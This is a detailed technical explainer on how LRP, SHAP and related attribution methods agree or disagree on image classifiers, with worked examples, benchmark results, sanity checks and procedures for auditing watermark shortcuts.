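- **Biases.** Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, discuss a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01 its output is 0.01. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives x a score of 0.01, while LRP-0 gives 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias.
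- **Activation functions that are not zero at zero**, such as the sigmoid. LRP's ratio can then become extremely large for small inputs, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps.
- **Products of activations.** DeepLIFT's scores may no longer add up to the change in output, so the equivalence does not carry over to attention.

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP often give similar scores even when LRP differs from both. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proved that, within a single layer, DeepLIFT's rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the same three channels of a multi-channel recording as most important, which the study cites as support for using DeepLIFT.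 This support is fairly weak, since two such closely related methods would probably agree even if both were misleading.

### A case where they must differ

Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a small network on which LRP and Shapley values cannot agree. It computes

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the four coalitions give:

| Present | Sum inside the ReLU | Output |
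|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| a only | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | 1 |

Whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP give the same scores here. GradientSHAP does so because the ReLU is active for only the first half of the path from the baseline, where the output rises at a rate of 1 with each input.

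LRP starts with an output of 1. The hidden neuron is off and contributes nothing, so the output's bias absorbs all the relevance and both inputs score 0. Changing the rule to LRP-γ or LRP-αβ doesn't help, because no relevance reaches the hidden neuron. (Software that redistributes the bias's share among the inputs would give 0.5 each, but only because the inputs are equal. At a = 1 and b = 3 it would give about 0.17 and 0.83, while the Shapley values would still be 0.5 each.)

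LRP's zeros correctly reflect that the hidden neuron added nothing to this output. They also match the effect of removing either input alone, which leaves the output at 1. But they don't show that the model ignores a and b, since removing both takes the output to 0. The Shapley values correctly divide that total effect of 1 between the two inputs, giving each 0.5 because their roles are identical. This doesn't mean that removing a alone would lower the output by 0.5. *Playing the Network Backward* calls the two approaches complementary, because SHAP explains each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, while LRP explains how relevance passes through the network.

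The output here is saturated, meaning it has stopped responding to more of the same evidence. This is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened photographs from black and recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output had saturated by the time the pixels reached 20% of their normal brightness. Intermediate layers saturated too, so the final softmax was not the only cause.

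*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found a related problem in recurrent networks whose behaviour was known in advance. When a setting that increases saturation went from 4 to 5, the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 96.1%, but the share of completely blank LRP maps also rose, from 0.2% to 2.2% of the sequences tested. A more accurate network can therefore be harder to explain with LRP.

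### AND and OR

When a and b can only be 0 or 1, the saturated network computes a logical OR, because either input is enough. A network that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is a logical AND, because it needs both. At a = b = 1 the two compare as follows:

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Fall in output when one input is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |

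The Shapley values are the same for both networks, although removing one input does not change the first network's output and reduces the second's to zero. If a is a dog's face and b is a watermark, an auditor who sees 0.5 for the watermark cannot tell whether the output requires both the face and the watermark or whether either one is enough.

LRP-0 distinguishes the two networks and even matches the effect of removing one input. But this depends on how the network does the calculation. Shrikumar and colleagues give another example, a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers by computing a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 5 and b = 3 it outputs 3, and removing either input takes it to 0. LRP-0 gives a no relevance and b all 3. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP give the same scores, while the Shapley values are 1.5 each. (Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a second rule for DeepLIFT, called RevealCancel,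 to deal with such cases by treating positive and negative contributions separately.)

### How closely maps agree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For images, they used ResNet-18, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012.

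KernelSHAP and LIME scored the segments that annotators had drawn in each photograph, and the two methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend heavily on whether the features are segments or pixels. This is plausible, but the methods differ between the two cases as well. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a linear model to the outputs for partly hidden images. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the distance from a baseline, while SmoothGrad omits that multiplication and measures only how sensitive the output is. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange if methods that compute different quantities agreed. Adding up the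 Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores over the same segments would have separated the effect of the features from the effect of the methods.

Similar methods don't always agree. On news articles, with words as features, KernelSHAP's correlations with the other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4.

The choice of agreement measure can also change which methods seem closest. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared three methods on 200 small pictures of clothing. The clothing study reports both the rank correlation over all pixels and the overlap between the top 10% of pixels:

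| Pair | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Integrated Gradients is closer to LIME by rank correlation but closer to SHAP by the overlap of the top pixels. Even the two methods that overlap most agree on only about a third of the pixels that would stand out in a heatmap, compared with an overlap of about 0.10 for random maps.

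The HiLRP paper compares LRP with Shapley values more directly. Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orders of the segments. They measured the rank correlation between these values and the scores from five methods, including saliency, which is the plain gradient.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
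| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Saliency | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06. HiLRP clearly agrees with SHAP better than Grad-CAM does on EfficientViT-B2, but Nishankar and colleagues treat the differences between the two methods on the other networks as noise. HiLRP also agrees with SHAP better than the gradient methods do on Swin-T and PVT-v2. This is a little surprising for Integrated Gradients, which is closer to SHAP in theory because it has an explicit baseline. Noise in the gradients may outweigh that advantage.

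A correlation of about 0.5 is only moderate, so an LRP map is a poor substitute for Shapley values for ranking particular segments. Some of the disagreement may come from sampling error in the Shapley estimates. Correlating two independent sets of Shapley estimates for the same images would show how high the correlation with LRP could go.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure each region's share of the total. Three regions with scores of 10, 9 and 1 have the same ranking as three with 10, 2 and 1, but the middle region has 45% of the total in the first case and 15% in the second. HiLRP's agreement on EfficientViT-B2 therefore doesn't validate percentages taken from its maps, whose scores add up to only 35% of the logit on that network.

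*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compares several LRP rules with an approximation of Shapley values on networks that identify errors in coded data. It reports that LRP gave less resolved scores and less clear interpretations, and uses this to justify the Shapley approximation. Clarity alone doesn't show that the approximation describes the network better. Tests in which researchers know the right answer in advance can help show whether it does.

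### Tests with a known answer

An early test of this kind, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), used computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them. One of its measures is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target object, where K is the number of pixels in that object. On questions the model answered correctly, LRP averaged 0.72 and Integrated Gradients 0.53.

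The benchmark counts relevance as correct if it falls on the object that the question is about, but the network may also have used other objects. LRP placed 0.87 of its relevance on that object and 0.96 on all the objects in the scene combined. The relevance on the other objects could be an error in the maps or a sign that the network compared objects.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, ran LRP and DeepSHAP on the same CNN. They generated 65-by-65-pixel images of circular and square frames and trained the network to decide which shape covered more area. The network correctly classified more than 99% of the test images. Frame pixels had the value 1 and all others 0. Compared with a blank image, each circle pixel should therefore count in favour of the class "circles" and each square pixel against it.

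They also tested a different coding of the same pictures. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first-layer biases to keep every output the same. The correlations below are for the original coding of their example images.

| Method | Correlation with the known answer | Map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP (LRP-0 at the top, α = 1 below) | 0.8–0.9 | Very different |
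| The same composite with a flat rule at the pixels | about 0.7 | Similar |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Similar |
| LRP-0 | 0.5–0.6 | Very different |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1 in every layer | 0.1–0.2 | Very different |

The best and worst results both came from LRP, so the choice of LRP rule mattered more here than the choice between LRP and SHAP. LRP-αβ did badly because it gave every frame the same sign. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats the rule for each layer as a choice researchers need to justify.

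After the shift, composite LRP gave no relevance to the inside of the frames, because those pixels were now zero. DeepSHAP's map stayed the same because its baseline came from the training data. A researcher would choose composite LRP after seeing only the original coding, but would probably choose DeepSHAP after seeing only the shifted coding.

The composite's high correlation may also be partly due to the design of the test. Mamalakis and colleagues derived the expected answer from the task, in which every pixel of a frame counts equally, but the network could have estimated each frame's area mainly from its edges or corners. If so, a rule that smooths the map would match the expected answer better while describing the network less accurately.

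Results can depend on the image background too. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed identical artificial lesions on brain scans and on random noise. LRP-0 found the lesions well on the scans but less well on the noise, and it sometimes marked lesions in images that had none. Because they trained a separate network for each background, the difference could come from the networks as well as from LRP. They did not test any SHAP method.

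Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used data sets built from logical rules such as AND and OR. Some inputs never affect the class, and their scores serve as a reference level that any input needed for the answer should exceed. They report that every method they analysed missed needed information in some situations. Many methods also gave the irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied widely, so a positive score was not by itself a sign of relevance.

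They acknowledge that an OR with two true inputs needs only one of them, so a map that highlights either input can be right. They also recommend scores for pairs of inputs, because a single score per input loses information about how inputs combine. For example, the OR and AND networks above have identical Shapley values.

### Working through a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and have comparable baselines, and then measuring their approximation errors, before reporting that they disagree. For LRP and SHAP, this leads to the following procedure:

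1. Explain the same number with both methods, such as the dog logit or the dog logit minus the cat logit. SHAP software often explains the probability by default.
2. Give SHAP a baseline of zero in the units that the network receives. If zero is a poor stand-in for a missing region, also compute SHAP with a better replacement, and treat any change as an effect of the baseline.
3. Use the same players. Add up the LRP scores over each region, and compute exact Shapley values with those regions as the players.
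4. Treat signs in the same way, starting with net scores.
5. Check each calculation. Repeat any sampled Shapley values with a different random seed, and compare the total of the LRP map with the logit. Fold any batch normalisation before running LRP, as in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, which compares SHAP and three LRP composites on the same models.
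6. Look for saturation by fading the suspected regions towards the baseline together. In the OR network, the output stays at 1 until both inputs have fallen to half their value, and then drops. An LRP map whose total is far below the logit is another warning sign.
7. Look for interaction between two regions by running the model with both, with each alone and with neither.

The last step gives a single number:

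interaction = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

The interaction between two regions is the model's output with both present, minus its output with each one alone, plus its output with neither. For the OR network this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means that the inputs can replace each other. For the AND network it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which means that each input has an effect only when the other is present. If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two regions add up, and their interaction can't explain why LRP and SHAP disagree. The calculation takes four model runs per pair, so it is practical for a watermark and a face but not for every pair of pixels.

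*GRANITE* (2026) takes a more general approach. It addresses two sources of disagreement, interactions between features and differences in how methods handle correlated features. It divides the possible inputs into groups within which these effects are small, so that different methods give more consistent explanations. In the photograph example, an auditor could explain pictures with a visible face separately from those without one. The watermark might have no effect in the first group and a large effect in the second, which would be more useful to know than the average of the two.

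Without a procedure like this, people tend to choose between conflicting explanations out of habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### How much agreement adds

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes strong disagreement between methods as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks, and adds that methods that agree closely can still all be wrong. How likely this is depends on how much the methods have in common.

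Suppose half of all suspected regions matter to a model, and each of two methods highlights 80% of the regions that matter and 20% of those that don't. If one method highlights a region, the chance that it matters is 80%. If both do and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 94%. But if the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 80%, and adding more methods with those same errors doesn't raise it.

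LRP-0, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are close to the second case on simple ReLU networks. In the network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, 5 and 3, all three methods give no credit to the 5, although removing it changes the output from 3 to zero. If that input were a watermark, an auditor who ran all three would get results that wrongly suggest the model doesn't use it.

Methods with different calculations can also share a weakness. In the earlier watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, both LRP and GradientSHAP with a zero baseline gave high scores to marks that were absent from the networks' training data. Both methods measure pixels against zero, which makes bright pixels likely to score highly. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value in each colour channel before averaging, so their scores can't show whether the two methods gave the same sign.

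The best check on an attribution is a method that is likely to fail in a different way. For example, composite LRP can be compared with exact Shapley values for a few regions, computed by replacing removed regions with generated content. The two methods use different calculations and do not share a baseline. If they agree, the result is less likely to come from a backward rule, sampling error or an unsuitable baseline.

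LRP and SHAP can give identical scores and still mislead readers about how much a model relies on each input. For inputs of 0 or 1, a network can compute OR as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). At a = b = 1, LRP-αβ with α = 1 and the Shapley values both assign 0.5 to each input, but setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1.

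## Checking that the map depends on what the model learned

LRP and SHAP maps of a photograph can agree because both follow the contrasts in the picture, whatever the network has learned. An edge filter, which uses no network, also outlines a dog and a watermark. To test whether a map depends on what the network learned, researchers change what it learned and compute the map again. They have done this by replacing trained weights with random numbers, and by training networks with and without a particular cue.

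### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the following test:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
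4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A network with random weights no longer recognises anything, so a map that explains its output should look different from the trained network's map. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't reflect the relationship between images and labels.

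"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the tests on Inception v3 and on small networks that classify digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the layers' weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized.

In maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception were randomised, and the absolute scores kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation for signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps also kept the structure of a bird after several blocks were randomised.

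Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying the gradient by the input, which keeps the input's pattern in the map even if the gradient is random. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are 1 and the rest are 0, and we make two maps by multiplying the picture by two independent sets of gradients drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The maps' signed scores have an expected correlation of zero, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58 because both maps are zero across the background.

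Convolution alone can also produce outlines. In a network with one filter layer whose outputs are added up, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active neurons around them, so they have the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so even a random filter can mark the edge.

An auditor who adds up absolute scores over a watermark therefore uses the part of the map that depends least on the trained weights.

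### How positive rules lose the last layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to LRP and several related backward rules, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. With LRP-αβ at α = 1 and β = 0, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were nearly identical. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but otherwise changed little.

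For example, suppose every layer has a left and a right neuron. The left neuron gets 70% of its positive evidence from the left neuron below and 30% from the right one, while the right neuron gets 40% from the left and 60% from the right. We start with all the relevance on the left neuron to explain "dog", and on the right neuron to explain "cat". The table gives the share of relevance that reaches the left side.

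| Layers passed | Explaining "dog" | Explaining "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

Each layer mixes the two shares and reduces the difference between them to 30% of what it was. After five layers, the map is almost the same for both classes. Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. A positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries at each layer, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix produces the same pattern from any starting relevance, and only the pattern's overall size and sign can differ.

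Negative contributions can preserve the class's influence on the map. If the two neurons compute 2a − b and 2b − a, with a = b = 1, LRP-0 triples the difference in their relevance at each layer. The class then strongly influences the map, but small differences also grow and make the map noisy. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that kept the influence of the last layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when they removed that interaction, it lost this influence too.

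A little negative relevance doesn't prevent convergence. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged, and even α = 5 converged considerably on ResNet-50. Larger values of α avoided the problem but produced noisy maps. LRP-0 doesn't converge, because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Methods that only run the model, such as KernelSHAP, don't converge either.

The usual composites, which use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, reduce the problem more for VGG-16, which has several such layers, than for ResNet-50, which has one. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence on ResNet-50 with a composite.

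### Flaws in the test itself

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can do badly on the randomisation test for good reasons. Most of them had helped develop LRP. They first pointed out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods on that test, but were clearly better at finding the regions that lowered the class score when blurred.

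One of their objections is that the test rewards noise. Researchers often compare maps with a similarity index called SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. The score is 1 for identical maps and nearly 0 for two maps of independent noise. A score near 0 counts as an excellent result, so a program that ignored the network and drew new random pixels every time would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on the test.

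Another objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no upper layer can use it, so a correct map gives it almost no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that grass and a lake surface stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a face stayed prominent. Residual connections leave even more intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits still correlated with their earlier values, so a correct map should have stayed similar too.

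These objections show that the test can't rank methods, but they don't rebut Sixt and colleagues' example of the cat and the spaniel, which used one trained network with no randomisation. A method's success at finding regions to blur doesn't rebut it either, because a map that depends only on the lower layers can still locate the main object, and blurring that object usually lowers the score. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good method should respond to the weights.

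Researchers still routinely use the test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the weights greatly changed the maps of a new transformer. The failures still have no settled explanation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps of modified backward rules represent the input information used in the decision, rather than a score for each input. If so, a watermark's presence in such a map might be meaningful, but its percentage of the total would have no clear meaning.

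For a regional claim, the test is most useful for ruling out a bad map. The auditor can compute the watermark's net share for the trained network and for several randomised copies, and record how much the logits changed. If the logits changed completely but the share stayed at 30%, the share is little evidence about the trained network. If the share did change, the map has passed only a weak test, because noise would change too. Randomising the weights also erases everything the network learned, so the test can't separate what it learned about watermarks from what it learned about dogs.

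### Training with and without the watermark

The experiment by Clark and colleagues isolates the watermark as a cue. The earlier accuracy figures showed that the networks trained with watermarks linked to dogs had learned a shortcut. Their AUROC also fell, to 0.86, when no test image had the watermark.

Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks for each version of the data (dog-linked, balanced and unmarked), using five random splits and five starting points. They ran every network on two copies of each test photograph that differed only in the mark. They computed maps with LRP-ε, LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1), GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution, a backward pass that keeps only positive signals. For comparison, they also treated the output of an edge filter and the image itself as attribution maps.

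The measure is the density ratio of the marked pixels, which is their share of the total absolute attribution divided by their share of the image area. The mark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it holds about 24% of the absolute attribution. The table gives the average ratios for dog photographs with the mark.

| Method | Trained on dog-linked marks | Trained on balanced marks | Trained without marks |
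|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Image itself | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

On the same photographs without the mark, the five attribution methods gave those pixels ratios between 0.97 and 1.24.

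Every method gave the highest ratio for networks that had never seen the mark, so high attribution is not a reliable sign of the shortcut. The first column is slightly higher than the second. Across all the networks, the presence of the mark in the test image explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in the ratio. Across only the dog-linked and balanced networks, it explained 61 to 70%, while whether the training marks were dog-linked or balanced explained only 2 to 3%.

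The 2 to 3% understates the effect of training because it pools photographs with and without the mark, and training could have little effect on the maps of those without it. Adding the mark to a dog photograph raised the LRP-αβ ratio by 0.93 in the dog-linked networks and by 0.65 in the balanced ones. For LRP-ε, the increases were 0.69 and 0.59. Learning the shortcut therefore affected the maps, but someone with only one network couldn't detect that effect. The networks trained without marks had an LRP-αβ increase of 1.71, so a large increase alone doesn't show that a network learned the shortcut.

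### Why bright pixels score highly

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The pictures were the same, and newly trained networks performed about as well as before. But adding the white mark now lowered the ratio for LRP-ε and GradientSHAP in all three kinds of network, and for Integrated Gradients in two of them. The ratio still rose for LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, which Clark and colleagues take as a sign that these two methods respond more to edges than to brightness.

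The reversal probably comes from multiplying by the input value. Suppose a pixel under the mark has a brightness of 0.9, and the dog logit rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. Gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 1.8. With the colours reversed, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of −2, so it scores −0.2. Both scores are correct, because turning the pixel black in the original image would lower the logit by 1.8, and turning it white would raise it by 0.2. Reversing the colours changes the baseline from black to white, and the white mark is much closer to the new baseline.

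A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with hue, lightness and saturation as the three input channels. In one version of the training data, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version reached an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on images where lightness had no link to the class.

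Darkness was as good a cue for "animal" as brightness was for "vehicle". Yet every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whatever the training. The baseline can explain this result too. Clark and colleagues used a baseline of zero. The average lightness was 1/3 in the darkened photographs, 1/2 in the unaltered ones and 2/3 in the brightened ones, so the distances from zero have the same order as the attributions. The darkened and brightened averages are equally far from 1/2, but it is unclear whether using that as the baseline would have revealed the cue.

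Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and brightened photographs when the network had learned the shortcut, as a method that detects the cue should. Yet its maps didn't depend on the later layers in the tests by Sixt and colleagues. A method that fails the randomisation test can therefore still be useful for some comparisons.

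### How far the salience result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on salience (strong brightness or contrast in the test image) and are largely independent of the model. Their results are good evidence that a high absolute score on a watermark does not show that the model uses it as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps are largely independent of the model.

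Using absolute scores discarded the signs, the part of the map that responded most to the weights in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The dog-linked networks may have given the mark consistently positive scores for "dog", while the others gave it mixed or negative ones. Net scores could then have separated the two groups even where absolute scores did not.

High attribution may also have correctly indicated that the networks relied on the mark. The networks trained without it had lower AUROC on marked images, so the mark affected their outputs. The balanced networks may have relied on it too, as a suppressor. But suppression can't explain the main pattern, because the ratios were highest in networks that had no chance to learn suppression.

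A more direct test would check whether the mark's score was higher in photographs where adding the mark changed the logit more. Clark and colleagues had both copies of every photograph but did not report this comparison. Their experiment therefore shows that attribution is a poor guide to whether the mark was informative in training, but not how well attribution tracks the mark's effect on the output.

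The experiment also used only one kind of CNN and the default settings of each method. Its only SHAP method was GradientSHAP with a black baseline. Exact Shapley values computed for whole regions, with the mark replaced by the original background, could behave differently.

Evidence from attempts to repair shortcuts is mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting networks that had learned a shortcut from small, very unbalanced data sets. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but the most consistent one used generated images that change the network's decision, not attribution maps. The study also used SpRAy, which clusters images by their LRP maps, to find which images contained the shortcut. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small.

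### Comparing with reference networks

A high score on a suspected cue means more if the same region scores lower in networks that had no reason to learn the cue. The comparison can work as follows:

1. Train several reference networks with the same architecture on data in which the cue is equally common in every class.
2. Compute the region's net and absolute shares for the audited network and the references, using the same images, output and attribution settings.
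3. Compute the region's share for an edge filter and for the raw image.
4. Check whether the audited network falls outside the range of the references.

The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. In the watermark experiment, LRP-ε gave a ratio of 1.84 for the dog-linked networks, which is above the 1.65 for the balanced networks but below the 2.17 for the networks trained without marks. Balanced networks are the better reference because they were trained on images with the mark, so its novelty doesn't raise their scores. If the only available references were trained without the cue, their scores are likely to be too high.

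The edge filter shows how much attribution the region might get from contrast alone. If a watermark has a ratio of 1.6 in both the network's map and the filter's output, the map adds no evidence of a shortcut. A higher ratio in the network's map isn't enough to establish a shortcut either, since most methods exceeded the filter's 1.58 even for the balanced networks.

One reference network is too few, because networks trained from different starting points give different maps. With five references, an audited network that was no different from them would still have the highest share one time in six. Nineteen references would reduce that chance to one in twenty. Training that many networks is practical for a small CNN but not for a large model.

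People can also deliberately make maps misleading, so an auditor who doesn't trust a model's supplier shouldn't rely on this comparison alone.

### Ranking regions across three networks

Some cues have no outline to measure. A network can learn to recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for instance, without anyone knowing which pixels it uses. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a comparison for such cases, called OSCAR. It uses three networks:

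- the test network, which someone wants to audit
- a balanced network, trained for the same task on data where the task label and the attribute, such as sex, are roughly unrelated
- an attribute network, trained to predict the attribute itself.

The program divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one ranking per network. If the test network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's.

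The two rankings could also be similar merely because both networks attend to the middle of a face, or because the same bright areas attract attribution in every map. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the balanced network's:

r(T,A | B) = [r(T,A) − r(T,B) · r(A,B)] / √{[1 − r(T,B)²] · [1 − r(A,B)²]}

If the rankings from the test and attribute networks have a correlation of 0.81, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the balanced network's ranking, their partial correlation controlling for that ranking is zero. Their correlations with the balanced network's ranking then account for all of the similarity between them.

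Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They used Grad-CAM for the main results and reported similar behaviour with AttnLRP on a vision transformer. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

The face and X-ray tests were easy in that only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the link between label and attribute, so the test network had learned from almost the same labels as the attribute network. The partial correlation fell as Achara and colleagues raised the share of such exceptions from 0.5% to 40%. For faces it became negative, although hair colour and gender were still linked in the training data. A low or negative value therefore doesn't rule out a weaker shortcut.

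They also checked whether a simple classifier could read the attribute from the networks' internal features. For faces and ResNet50, it did so almost equally well in the test network (AUROC 0.98) and the balanced one (0.97). Yet the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst group, which suggests a network can store information about gender without using it for the task.

OSCAR compares only the order of the regions, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on any of them. It also requires aligned images, such as cropped faces. Its p-values for ResNet50 are probably too low, because the significance tests treat at least 64 regions as interchangeable, while the underlying Grad-CAM map has only 49 positions and neighbouring regions share much of their attribution.

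Achara and colleagues then used the maps to change the network's behaviour. They reduced the weight of the regions linked to gender in the last layer's features and increased the weight of those linked to hair colour. On faces, this raised ResNet50's accuracy for its worst group from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same method raised it only from 26% to 30%, and a second network, InceptionV3, became slightly worse.

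## Testing a reliance claim by changing the region

A reliance claim is about how the output responds when a region's content changes, so the direct test is to change the region and run the model again. A map can't replace this experiment. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, give LRP a new mathematical foundation, but they still describe it as a division of the output among the inputs rather than a prediction of how the output would respond to a change. On 200 photographs of cats and dogs, their maps for VGG-16 gave the head about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. These maps don't show whether covering the head would change the output more than covering an equal area of the body, but testing that takes only two more model runs per photograph.

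### Replacement, control and repetition

The test works as follows:

1. Choose the output, the region and the kind of replacement before looking at any results.
2. Replace the region's content and record the change in the output.
3. Replace the content of a control region of the same size in the same way, and record that change too.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.
5. Repeat with fresh replacements, and then on many images.

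Suppose a model gives a photograph with a watermark a dog logit of 8. The logit falls to 5 when grass from another photograph replaces the watermark, and to 7.5 when grass replaces an equal area in the opposite corner. The second edit is a control, and its fall of 0.5 estimates the effect of making any such edit, for example by leaving a visible seam. Subtracting this from the first fall of 3 gives an estimated effect of 2.5 for the watermark.

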